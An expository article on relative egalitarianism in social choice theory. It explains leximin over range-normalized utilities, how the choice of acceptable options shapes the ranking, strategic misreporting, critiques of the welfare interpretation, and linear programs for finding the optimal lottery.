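# Relative egalitarianism: leximin over range-normalized utilities

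## What relative egalitarianism does and the problem it answers

Relative egalitarianism is a rule in social choice theory, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single ranking for the group. The rule scores outcomes for each person on a scale from 0, for that person's worst available outcome, to 1, for their best. It then ranks outcomes by the lowest score anyone gets, breaking ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. The economist Yves Sprumont derived the rule from a set of axioms in *On relative egalitarianism* (2012) and proposed it for a benevolent third party who knows what each person prefers and has to decide for them all.

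Such rules have a literature because majority voting, the obvious method, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) starts with an example of three voters and three policies: disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first voter ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war to hot war and hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament and disarmament to cold war. A majority therefore prefers disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, which is a cycle. Arrow then proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet all five of a set of conditions that look reasonable, such as that no single person dictates the result.

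One of the five conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's choice from a set of options depend only on how people rank those options against one another. Arrow's illustration is an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. The officials should be able to strike out his name and count the votes as though nobody had ranked him. Relative egalitarianism drops this condition, which lets it use information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

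### Lotteries and utility numbers

Suppose Ann ranks option a above option c, and c above option b. (An option, here and below, is a sure social outcome.) Her ranking doesn't show whether c is nearly as good as a or barely better than b. Economists measure this with lotteries, which are probability distributions over options. They offer Ann a choice between c for certain and a lottery that yields a with probability p and b otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and c if p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.7, she is indifferent. This method, called the standard gamble, places c seventy percent of the way up from b to a.

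John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, meaning that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, the probability-weighted average, is higher. The numbers 1 for a, 0.7 for c and 0 for b represent Ann's preferences, but so do 30, 27 and 20, or 100, 40 and −100. If v is a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function for a person, then so is k·v + m for any positive k and any m. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the ratios between the gaps in Ann's utilities are the same on every scale, and her choices provide no way to compare her unit with anyone else's.

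This matters once a second person's utilities are added to Ann's. Suppose Ben ranks the same options in the opposite order, b above c above a, and is indifferent between c and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of b and a 60 percent chance of a. On a scale from 0 to 1, his utilities are 0 for a, 0.4 for c and 1 for b. Adding them to Ann's gives 1 for a, 1.1 for c and 1 for b, so c has the highest total. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but the totals become 10 for a, 7.4 for c and 1 for b, so a has the highest. If Ben's utilities are multiplied by ten instead, b has the highest total.

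Prioritizing the worst-off person has the same problem. If we subtract 5 from each of Ann's utilities, she is the worst off whatever happens, so prioritizing the worst off means giving her a. If we subtract 5 from each of Ben's instead, it means giving him b. Endriss (2010) makes this point about egalitarian criteria in general in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, where he notes that multiplying one person's utilities by a constant can change who counts as worst off and so reverse the choice.

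Both kinds of rule therefore need an interpersonal comparison, a basis for comparing a step on Ann's scale with a step on Ben's. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists four proposals from economics. One treats the smallest difference a person can notice as worth the same for everybody. Another treats answers to happiness surveys as direct measurements. John Harsanyi proposed asking what people would prefer if they did not know whose life they would lead. Relative egalitarianism builds on the fourth proposal, which sets each person's vNM utility to 0 at a bad option and 1 at a good one, usually the worst and the best.

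### The two steps of the rule

The calculation starts from what Sprumont calls the acceptable set: the options that are both feasible and ethically permissible, together with all lotteries over them. (The choice of that set affects every number that follows.) Take any vNM utility function v for a given person. That person's normalized utility for an option or lottery x is

u(x) = [v(x) − v(worst)] / [v(best) − v(worst)],

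where "worst" and "best" are the person's own worst and best acceptable options. The arbitrary zero and unit drop out. Ann's 30, 27 and 20 become 1, 0.7 and 0, and so do her 100, 40 and −100.

Each option now has a vector of normalized utilities, with one entry per person, and the remaining step is to rank the vectors. Maximin ranks them by their lowest entry alone. Leximin sorts each vector from lowest to highest and compares the lowest entries, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on until it finds a difference. If it finds none, the two vectors tie.

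In an example from Endriss that uses raw utilities, three people divide four items. One division gives them utilities of 10, 28 and 25. Another gives everything to the first person and produces utilities of 40, 0 and 25. Leximin ranks the first division higher because its lowest utility is 10 rather than 0, even though its total is smaller (63 against 65). Maximin gives the same ranking here, but the two rules differ on vectors such as (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5). Maximin ranks these equally because both have a minimum of 1, although moving from (1, 7, 8) to (1, 3, 5) makes two people worse off and nobody better off. Leximin also compares the second-lowest utilities, 7 and 3, and so ranks (1, 7, 8) higher.

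The standard illustration of the whole rule has two people, Ann and Ben, whose only acceptable options are a and b. Ann wants a and Ben wants b. Writing Ann's normalized utility first, a gives (1, 0) and b gives (0, 1). Sorted from lowest to highest, both vectors are (0, 1), so the rule ranks a and b equally. A fair coin between them gives each person 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The coin ranks above both a and b because its lowest utility is 0.5, while theirs is 0. A lottery that yields a with probability p, and b otherwise, gives (p, 1 − p), and it ranks higher the closer p is to one half. Even when p is 0.9, the lottery ranks above choosing a for certain, because Ben gets 0.1 instead of 0.

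Relative utilitarianism, which adds up normalized utilities, ranks all these lotteries equally because p and 1 − p always sum to 1. Sprumont proposed relative egalitarianism in response to this indifference. Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen had criticized the same indifference in classical utilitarianism, arguing that a lottery at least gives everyone a chance.

The 0.5s describe Ann's and Ben's prospects before the coin lands. Afterwards one of them has 1 and the other has 0, as they would have without the coin. A person with vNM preferences also could not hold the group's ranking, because anyone with such preferences who is indifferent between a and b is indifferent to a coin flip between them as well. Sprumont's framework permits the group to rank the options this way. A compromise does not have to be a lottery. If c joins the acceptable set, Ann's and Ben's best and worst options don't change,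 and c gives (0.7, 0.4), so it ranks above a and b but below the coin.

### Why scaling by range gives up Arrow's condition

The same two people can illustrate the conflict with independence of irrelevant alternatives. The acceptable set is still a, b and c, and under the preferences above, a gives (1, 0) and b gives (0, 1), so the two tie. Now suppose Ann comes to find c so much worse than b that she is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of a and a 20 percent chance of c. Her normalized utilities become 1 for a, 0.8 for b and 0 for c, while Ben's are unchanged. Option a still gives (1, 0), but b now gives (0.8, 1), so b ranks above a.

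Society's ranking of a and b has changed although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their own ranking of the two, which violates Arrow's condition. This happens because the gap between a and b used to cover Ann's whole range and now covers a fifth of it, while it still covers all of Ben's. Any method that measures intensity relative to a person's range will behave this way, because the endpoints of the range are options, and people's opinions of those options affect the result.

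Arrow objected to the same behaviour in rank-order voting, where each place on a ballot earns a fixed number of points. In his example, three voters rank four candidates and x wins, but if y is removed, x only ties with z, even though every voter ranks y below x. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation that takes the opposite view, that this kind of independence must be given up if comparisons between people have to rest on preferences alone. Evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x can only come from how the two compare x and y with other alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of Arrow's condition that requires society's ranking to ignore the intensity of preferences.

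Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on whether the intensity of preferences should count. Someone who thinks Ann's mild preference for a should weigh as much as Ben's strong preference for b has no reason to adopt relative egalitarianism. Sprumont still keeps a weaker independence axiom, which allows the ranking of existing options to change only when new options change someone's best or worst outcome.

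### Where the rule comes from

The scaling is much older than the rule. Fleurbaey and Zuber tried to trace it, and report that Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) attributes the idea to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation, and that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used it in 1957 without citing anybody. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that the standard gamble already produces a scale from 0 to 1 between two arbitrary options, so the idea is in a sense as old as vNM utility. Arrow, Luce and Raiffa all criticized the further step of using the scaling to compare people.

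Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used the scaled numbers in an egalitarian way. They studied bargaining between two people and showed that four axioms lead to a unique solution, which equalizes the bargainers' normalized utilities, whereas relative utilitarianism would maximize their sum. Sprumont notes that economists generally credit them with the first modern formulation of relative egalitarianism. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended their solution to any number of people with a lexicographic rule. Both papers are about bargaining, where a solution picks one point from a set of feasible utility vectors and leaves the rest unranked.

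Work on ranking all the options began with relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens circulated a discussion paper on it in December 1993 and published the final version in 1999. Sprumont introduced the egalitarian counterpart in a 2009 University of Montreal working paper, *Relative Egalitarianism and Related Criteria*. The resulting article appeared online in February 2012 and in print in 2013, so citations give either year.

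### Comparisons that the rule constructs

Relative egalitarianism uses only people's preference orderings over lotteries. Sprumont says explicitly that his framework contains no utility information, and he defines a rule as something that turns a list of individual orderings into a social ordering. So when Ann has 0.7 at option c and Ben has 0.4, the rule treats Ben as worse off even though nobody has measured how well off either of them is. Each number represents the gamble that person would accept in place of c. Ranking Ben's 0.4 below Ann's 0.7 is a stipulation, which follows from counting everyone's best acceptable option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad.

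Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Luce and Raiffa object to this scaling with the example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over one dollar. If only the dollar is at stake, each person has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it, so the scale treats their stakes as equal. Defenders of the scaling, including John Isbell and Uzi Segal, reply that they never claimed the two stakes feel the same. They hold that fairness requires treating each person's best option as equivalent for social evaluation, and likewise each person's worst. This answers the charge of bad measurement, but the poor person can still ask why fairness should disregard what a dollar is worth to each of them. Fleurbaey and Zuber, who go on to propose a different scale, regard that question as open.

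Attitudes to risk raise a further difficulty. A cautious person demands better odds before giving up a middling option for a gamble, so the standard gamble assigns that option a higher number. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that, on a scale from worst to best, the more risk-averse of two people with the same consumption therefore counts as better off, although most of us would think of risk aversion as a burden. Under leximin, this can determine who gets priority. If Ben had been more cautious and had demanded an 80 percent chance of b before giving up c, his normalized utility at c would have been 0.8, and the rule would have counted Ann, at 0.7, as worse off.

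## Fixing the outcomes and scaling each person's utility

A planner must decide which options are acceptable before scaling each person's utility function, and two planners who decide differently can get opposite rankings from the same preferences.

### Which options belong in the acceptable set

Sprumont says an acceptable option has to be "just" as well as feasible, and he suggests "lawful" as a rough substitute for "just". If a city council is choosing a site for a waste plant, the acceptable set contains every site that the council can afford and may legally build on, plus the lotteries over those sites. Dumping the waste in the river is feasible but not acceptable. Sprumont gives no general procedure for deciding which feasible options are acceptable. He calls this a fundamental ethical issue that nobody can settle without knowing what the options are.

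Once the council has drawn up its list, the rule doesn't use people's opinions of anything outside it. Sprumont concedes that this is a serious restriction but accepts it because people's preferences over lotteries that involve arbitrary options are hard to find out, and because no option outside the list is a natural reference point.

Because the scale depends on the set, the ranking of two options can change when the set grows. Sprumont argues that a fair rule must allow this. Suppose only a and b are acceptable and two people rank them in opposite orders, so a and b tie. Then c becomes acceptable. One person ranks a first, b second and c last, and the other ranks them in reverse. Option b is now a compromise, so a society that values compromise should rank it above a. A rule that fixed the ranking of a and b would keep them tied.

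Dhillon and Mertens also have feasible and just options in mind, but they want a far more inclusive set. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, quote them as wanting it to contain "each person's best and worst alternative within the 'universal' set", as well as the options under discussion. The council would then scale a resident's utility over everything that could legitimately happen to that resident, and the waste plant would account for only a small part of the range. A set this large can stay the same from one decision to the next, so a newly proposed site would rarely change anyone's endpoints. But the council would have to ask residents about lotteries over outcomes that have nothing to do with waste.

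According to Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, the choice between a narrow and a universal set corresponds to a choice between two axioms, both of which they find in Arrow's framework. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they read it, forbids society to use preferences over options outside the menu (the currently feasible options). Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without listing it as an axiom, requires that removing options from the menu not change the ranking of the rest. No rule can satisfy both axioms and also treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and give society vNM preferences.

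When Peitler and Schlag relax menu independence, the only rule left is the sum of utilities scaled over the menu. When they instead relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only rule left is the sum of utilities scaled over all possible options, feasible or not. Their theorems concern sums, but anyone who applies leximin to scaled utilities must also choose between these two ways of scaling, and Sprumont chooses the menu.

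Each restriction has a counterexample. Peitler and Schlag take theirs for menu independence from Sen. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. The guest's choices are consistent, because taking one of two apples doesn't mean taking the last one. Fairness between people might likewise depend on what else is available.

Their example against the other restriction comes from David Pearce. Somebody must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness and is cured under y but dies under x. If x and y are the only options, the scaled utilities are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) for x and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for y. The sum is 4 for x and 1 for y. Leximin also ranks x higher, because the lowest entry is 0 under both options and the second-lowest is 1 under x and 0 under y.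 So leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off, selects the option in which one child dies so that four others can have one more toy each. If lotteries are available, it selects a coin toss between x and y.

Peitler and Schlag's remedy is to add options that are possible but not on the menu. In each of these, one of the four healthy children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. If each healthy child would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of dying in exchange for the extra toy, then each one's utility for y is above 0.999999. The sick child's utility is still 0 under x and is at or near 1 under y, so both leximin and the sum now choose y.

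Someone who prefers Sprumont's narrower set can reply that x was never "just" and should not have been on the list. That gives the right answer, but the answer then comes from the judgment that x is unacceptable, not from the rule.

Gonczarowski and Segev propose a third set, the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options and lotteries that can't be improved on for one person without making another worse off. They scale each person's utility so that the person's worst outcome on the frontier gets 0 and the best gets 1. Options off the frontier can get values below 0. Gonczarowski and Segev average the scaled utilities rather than applying leximin, but their scale would work with either rule.

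Their reason is that a bad option nobody has reason to choose should have no influence. Arrow had already complained that scaling over all options gives such options influence, and he called the resulting sum "extremely unsatisfactory". Under frontier scaling, adding or removing a dominated option (one that is no better for anybody than some available alternative) changes nothing. A planner also doesn't have to decide whether to include catastrophes such as the death of everyone in the set. In Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms, the choice between the two scales depends on a single condition in the independence axiom. Their version applies when a change in the options leaves everybody's worst efficient outcome in place. If the axiom instead applies when everybody's worst outcome overall stays in place, the axioms lead back to relative utilitarianism.

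Finding the endpoints is harder when only efficient outcomes count, because a planner has to know which outcomes are efficient. Gonczarowski and Segev study the assignment of n objects to n people without money. A person's best efficient outcome is their favourite object. Other researchers have shown that deciding whether some efficient assignment gives a person a particular object is computationally intractable in general, so Gonczarowski and Segev find the worst efficient outcome another way. Their algorithm starts from the person's least preferred object and works upward, stopping at the first object for which everyone else can be matched to an object they prefer to it. They prove that this object is the endpoint and that the search runs in polynomial time.

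### Obtaining the numbers

Normalized utility is (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U), where the minimum and maximum are taken over the acceptable options. Including lotteries changes neither, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its options and cannot fall outside their range.

A planner can measure a person's normalized utilities without first knowing U by using standard gambles between that person's best and worst acceptable options. If the person is indifferent between x and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best option and a 0.3 chance of the worst, then U(x) = 0.7 × max U + 0.3 × min U, so the normalized value of x is 0.7. With m options, each person names the best and worst, then gives the probability that makes them indifferent for each of the other m − 2. Lotteries require no further questions because their values follow from those of the options.

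The planner can also test the answers. If a person has given 0.7 to x and 0.35 to y, they should be indifferent between y for certain and a coin toss between x and their worst option. If they are not, their preferences do not meet the vNM conditions (or they answered carelessly), and the number given to y depends on which gamble the planner used.

When the acceptable set grows, the planner can update a person's old values by asking one more question per new endpoint. If a new option is worse for the person than all the old ones, the planner asks what value q the old worst option has on the new scale, and each old value u becomes q + (1 − q)u. If a new option is better than all the old ones, the planner asks for the value r of the old best option, and each old value u becomes r × u. A new worst option therefore raises all of the person's old values below 1, and a new best option lowers all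 those above 0. Both changes shrink the differences between the old options' values.

### An option nobody wants can change the result

Maya and Tom face three options, with raw utilities (Maya's first) of (10, 3) for a, (4, 10) for b and (0, 0) for d. Each person's utilities range from 0 to 10, so the normalized utilities are (1, 0.3) for a, (0.4, 1) for b and (0, 0) for d. The lowest entry is 0.3 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for d, so relative egalitarianism ranks b first.

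Now e becomes acceptable, with raw utilities of (5, −10). Maya and Tom both prefer a to e, so there is no reason to choose e. Maya's range is unchanged, but Tom's now runs from −10 to 10, so his value for a becomes (3 + 10) / 20 = 0.65. Option a now gives (1, 0.65) and b still gives (0.4, 1). The lowest entries are 0.65 and 0.4, so the rule ranks a first, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

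Adding e changes the sum of normalized utilities in the same direction, raising it from 1.3 to 1.65 for a and leaving it at 1.4 for b. The effect also persists with lotteries. The best lottery between a and b, according to leximin, assigns a probability of 46 percent to a before e is added and 63 percent afterwards.

Maya gains from having e on the list, so she has a motive to propose it and other outcomes that would be terrible for Tom. Tom can retaliate. If he gets the group to accept f, with raw utilities of (−10, 5), Maya's value for b rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The lowest entries are then 0.65 for a and 0.7 for b, so b ranks first again. Each of them benefits from making the other person's worst case worse, because the real options then score higher on that person's scale.

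Adding a new best option has a different effect. Suppose that instead of e the group adds g, with raw utilities of (0, 20), which is the best option for Tom and ties with the worst for Maya. Tom's values for a and b are halved, to 0.15 and 0.5. Under leximin this strengthens his case for b over a, because he now looks worse off at a. Under the sum it weakens his case, because his gap between a and b has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.35 while Maya's is still 0.6.

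| Options used for the scale | a | b | First by leximin | First by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | (1, 0.3) | (0.4, 1) | b | b |
| a, b, d, e | (1, 0.65) | (0.4, 1) | a | a |
| a, b, d, e, f | (1, 0.65) | (0.7, 1) | b | b |
| a, b, d, g | (1, 0.15) | (0.4, 0.5) | b | a |
| Efficient outcomes of a, b, d, with or without e | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | a and b tie | a and b tie |

(The entries for the first choice leave lotteries aside.)

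The last row shows the effect of frontier scaling. The efficient outcomes are a, b and the lotteries between them, so Maya's scale runs from b to a and Tom's from a to b. This removes the influence of option e, but also that of d, which had distinguished a from b. If d is what happens when the two fail to agree, one might want it to count, and bargaining theory gives such an outcome a special role as the disagreement point.

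Frontier scaling is also sensitive to new options that dominate old ones. Suppose h, with raw utilities of (5, 10), is added to a, b and d. Option h is better than b for Maya and equal to it for Tom, so b drops off the frontier and Maya's zero point rises to her utility for h. Her value for b becomes −0.2, and a now ranks above b. Full-range scaling would leave the values of a, b and d unchanged, because h doesn't change either person's highest or lowest utility.

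Who controls the list therefore matters on any of these scales, though in different ways. In a later paper of Sprumont's, from 2019, the planner supplies the set of relevant options as part of the problem. Peitler and Schlag write that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking that set. They say their own axioms determine the relevant set. That is true once someone has listed all the possible options, but that list can itself be disputed. The most practical safeguard is probably to fix the criteria for acceptability before anyone knows how particular options would affect the result. Under Sprumont's definition, Tom could also object that e is a gratuitous harm and so not "just". That objection is strongest against the most blatant additions and weaker against an option that is merely unpleasant for him.

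### Small stakes, extreme outcomes and indifference

The toys case is an extreme version of Luce and Raiffa's one-dollar gamble, since trivial and grave stakes get the same range. A larger set of outcomes can correct this, as it did for the children, but one extreme outcome in the set then pushes the scaled utilities of all the ordinary ones close together.

Suppose everyone's 0 is a catastrophe. Maya's everyday options then lie between 0.90 and 0.91 on her scale, and Tom's between 0.95 and 0.99 on his. Leximin favors Maya in every everyday conflict because her best everyday option scores lower than his worst, even though her stake is at most 0.01 and his can be as large as 0.04. Maximizing the sum would favor Tom whenever his stake was larger. Maya's numbers are lower only because she would accept a greater risk of the catastrophe for a chance at her best outcome, which is an odd reason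 to give her priority when the two of them choose where to eat dinner. The figures are also hard to measure. If most values lie above 0.99, the ranking depends on whether a person can tell a risk of 4 in 1,000 from a risk of 5 in 1,000.

In some settings the endpoints don't exist. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if options are levels of consumption and people always want more, there is no best outcome and utility may have no maximum. Sprumont avoids this by assuming that there are finitely many acceptable sure options. A planner dividing income would have to impose a cap, and the cap would affect everyone's scaled utilities.

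For a person who is indifferent between all acceptable options, the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Sprumont assigns such a person 1 everywhere, and Peitler and Schlag assign 0. The choice doesn't affect leximin, because adding the same entry to every vector never changes the ranking. It does affect maximin, since a 0 in every vector would make all options tie, while a 1 has no effect.

The ranking can change when an indifferent person acquires a slight preference. Suppose Lee joins Maya and Tom, and only a, b and d are acceptable. While Lee is indifferent among them, a gives (1, 0.3, 1) and b gives (0.4, 1, 1), so leximin ranks b first. If Lee then comes to find b very slightly worse than a and d, but remains indifferent between those two, his normalized utility is 0 for b and 1 for a and d. Option b now gives (0.4, 1, 0), so leximin ranks a first. The sum also changes its first choice from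 b to a. The effect is the same however slight Lee's preference is, unless he is completely indifferent.

A defender of the rule can answer that "very slightly" has no meaning here, because Lee's choices among lotteries over a, b and d would be the same if he detested b. Showing that he barely minds b would require comparing it with something outside the set, such as losing a finger, and that amounts to arguing for a larger set. This reply is correct given the information in the framework, but it does little to help a planner who knows that Lee doesn't much care.

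### Exaggeration and misreporting

Normalization removes one simple way to cheat. If Tom multiplies all his utilities by a thousand or subtracts a million from each, his normalized values stay the same. Aziz (2019) explains in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that when a planner maximizes the sum of raw utilities, a person who reports the highest number for every item gets all the items. When the planner instead looks after the person with the lowest utility, a person can gain by reporting low numbers.

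People can, however, gain by misreporting their utilities for intermediate options. In the earlier example with a, b and d, the honest values are (1, 0.3) for a and (0.4, 1) for b, so the rule ranks b first. Maya prefers a. If she claims that b is worth only 0.2 to her, the lowest entries become 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b, and she gets a. Tom can respond by claiming that a is worth only 0.1 to him, which restores b. Each has a reason to report a lower value than the other until both rate their second choice no higher than their worst, and a and b then tie. Maya's false report would also succeed if options were ranked by the sum of utilities, since it lowers b's total from 1.4 to 1.2 and leaves a's at 1.3.

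Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies strategic behaviour when people divide several goods and a planner applies relative utilitarianism to the utility functions they report. It looks for Nash equilibria, meaning sets of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium outcomes always include a constrained version of the division that people with equal incomes and the same true utilities would reach by trading at market-clearing prices. Under some further conditions there are no other equilibria, at least when people do not randomize their reports. A planner who wanted to apply relative utilitarianism to people's true utilities might therefore not get the intended outcome. Sobel's theorem is about maximizing the sum of normalized utilities and does not automatically carry over to leximin.

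### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Even honest and precise answers leave open what the numbers represent. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all have vNM preferences, and society respects unanimity, then society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in 1976, in an argument John Weymark later made formal, that the vNM conditions restrict only how a person ranks lotteries. Expected utility represents that ranking, but so does its square root or its cube, as long as the numbers stay in the same order. Expected utility is convenient to calculate with, but nothing in a person's choices makes it, rather than one of these other functions, the measure of how well off the person is.

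Relative egalitarianism is less exposed to this objection than the sum, because leximin uses only comparisons of levels. If everybody's true welfare were the square root of their normalized utility, leximin would rank all options as before, since taking square roots preserves the order of utility levels across people. The sum might rank them differently. For example, it ranks (1, 0.1) above (0.5, 0.5), with totals of 1.1 and 1, but after taking square roots the totals are about 1.32 and 1.41, so the ranking reverses.

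Leximin's ranking can change when the right transformation differs between people. Suppose Maya's welfare is the cube of her normalized utility and Tom's is the square root of his. In the example with a, b and d, her value for b falls from 0.4 to 0.064 and his value for a rises from 0.3 to about 0.55. Leximin then ranks a above b, although both scales still run from 0 to 1.

Weymark has since co-written a reply to the objection. In *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure how strongly a person prefers p to q by the difference between their normalized utilities. This is the amount by which the chance of the person's best outcome would have to change to make up for getting q instead of p. They say that treating these strengths of preference as comparable between people is a normative judgment by whoever is evaluating the options, and they do not claim that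 preferences reveal this to be the correct measure of welfare. They follow Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration.

Karni and Weymark give three reasons for making the judgment with these numbers and not with their cubes, which also run from 0 to 1. First, probability differences are a natural way to measure intensity. Second, expected utilities are easy to compute, because the values of the sure options determine those of all lotteries. Third, if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength between p and q, their preferences are also equally strong between any two mixtures of p and q, which would not be true if strength were measured by the cubes. They admit that all three are contentious. The first two seem weak grounds for deciding whose interests prevail, since a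 natural, easily calculated measure can still be unfair.

Karni and Weymark defend comparisons of gains and losses, which adding utilities requires, but relative egalitarianism requires comparisons of levels. They also describe an assumption from a 1998 paper by Karni that would allow such comparisons. Karni stipulated that people are equally well off if they all have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst. Someone who accepts that as a moral principle can apply leximin to normalized utilities without committing the error Sen described.

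Deciding whether to accept it is harder. A person in chronic pain may have a miserable life even under their best acceptable option. The scale still assigns that option a 1, the same value it assigns to a healthy person's best acceptable option. Karni and Weymark endorse this consequence. In their approach, differences in people's capacity for well-being have no normative significance. This position is easier for a utilitarian to hold, because without it they might have to give resources to whoever enjoys them most. An egalitarian usually wants to help people whose lives go badly, and the scale removes the information needed to identify them.

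Aziz collects computer scientists' reasons for normalizing, some of which do not depend on claims about welfare. Besides removing arbitrary units, normalization gives people an equal say, as giving each person one vote does. It lets a planner aim for a share of what each person could have had instead of an absolute amount. In some settings, utility can represent how certain a person is of liking an item. Another reason, which Aziz calls "somewhat 'self-serving'", is technical, since without bounds on utility, researchers can prove almost nothing about how close a procedure comes to the best possible total.

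Many of the papers he discusses scale each person's utilities to add up to 1 across all items, rather than setting the worst to 0 and the best to 1. The argument about equal say fits the first method best, since it gives every person the same total to distribute. Under the second, a person who likes nine options out of ten has a much larger total than a person who likes only one.

Aziz adds his own justification, which avoids comparing people. Suppose an outcome achieves 90 percent of the highest possible sum of normalized utilities. Then no alternative would still make somebody better off and nobody worse off after everyone's utility in it was cut to 90 percent. Such an alternative would have a sum above the highest possible one. This guarantee still holds if each person's utilities are multiplied by a different positive constant, so it doesn't depend on the units of people's real utilities.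 But it does depend on the zero point, which moves with the acceptable set on a scale from worst to best.

Fleurbaey and Zuber agree that the comparison has to rest on a value judgment but propose a different one. Their options are levels of consumption, and they scale vNM utilities so that everybody has the same utility at the poverty line and gains the same amount from a small increase in consumption there. If people are risk-averse, anyone below the line then has a stronger claim to extra consumption than anyone above it. Away from the line, the more risk-averse of two people with equal consumption counts as worse off, which reverses the tendency of the worst-to-best scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose their scale for utilitarianism but note that other criteria could use it too. It does not depend on anybody's best or worst outcome, so adding an option like e would not change Tom's utilities.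 However, a planner needs a poverty line and a single measure of consumption to apply it, and a choice between sites for a waste plant may involve neither.

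## Ranking options and finding the best lottery with leximin

Once everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, a planner can rank a short list of sure options by hand. Suppose three people, A, B and C, have these normalized utilities for four options:

| Option | A | B | C | Sorted from lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| r | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 1) |
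| s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0.2, 0.2) |

Option r ranks first because its lowest entry is 0.4, while the lowest entry for p, q and s is 0. The second-lowest entry is 0.5 for p and q but 0.2 for s, so s ranks last. Options p and q have the same sorted vector, so they tie.

Comparing two lotteries is almost as easy, since each person's utility for a lottery is a weighted average of their utilities for its possible outcomes. An even chance of p or r gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.75), which ranks below getting r with certainty because its lowest utility is 0.2, while r's is 0.4. Finding the best lottery takes more work because there are infinitely many.

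### The sequence of linear programs

A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve very large ones. Here the unknowns are the probability x_j of each option j and a number t, and the first program is:

maximize t, subject to Σ_j x_j · u_i(j) ≥ t for every person i, with all x_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j x_j = 1.

Its solution is the highest utility that a lottery can guarantee to everybody. Maximin stops here. Leximin continues as follows:

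1. Find the people who cannot exceed t in any optimal solution. To test a person, maximize that person's utility while everyone else keeps at least t. If the maximum is t, the person cannot exceed it.
2. Fix those people's utilities at t.
3. Solve the first program again for everyone else, with a new t and with the fixed utilities as constraints.
4. Repeat until everyone's utility is fixed.

Each round fixes at least one person. If everyone still in the program could exceed t in some optimal solution, the planner could choose one such solution for each person and draw one of the chosen solutions at random. Each person would then get more than t in at least one solution and at least t in the rest, so their average would exceed t, and t would not have been the maximum. With n people, there are therefore at most n rounds and n(n + 1)/2 tests.

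In the example, A's expected utility is x_p + 0.4x_r + 0.2x_s and B's is x_q + 0.4x_r + 0.2x_s. Their sum is x_p + x_q + 0.8x_r + 0.4x_s, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when r and s have probability 0. So A and B can both get 0.5 only if p and q each have probability 0.5. C gets 0.5 from either option, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) after one round.

The coin ranks above r, although r was the best sure option. Moving 10 percent of the probability from the coin to r would lower A's and B's expected utilities by 0.01 each and raise C's by 0.05. Leximin still ranks the coin higher, and would do so however large C's gain was.

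If r is instead (0.5, 0.5, 1), the first program still gives t = 0.5, but every lottery that gives p and q equal probabilities achieves it, whatever the probability of r. A and B have utility 0.5 in all of these lotteries, whereas C's utility ranges from 0.5 to 1. In the second round, the planner fixes A's and B's utilities at 0.5 and maximizes C's. Leximin therefore picks r for certain, although maximin ranks r equal to an equal coin flip between p and q.

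This variant also shows why the tests in step 1 are necessary. The software might solve the first program by returning the coin, which gives all three people exactly 0.5. A planner who fixed everyone with a utility of t in that solution would fix C at 0.5 and never find r.

### One best utility vector, possibly many lotteries

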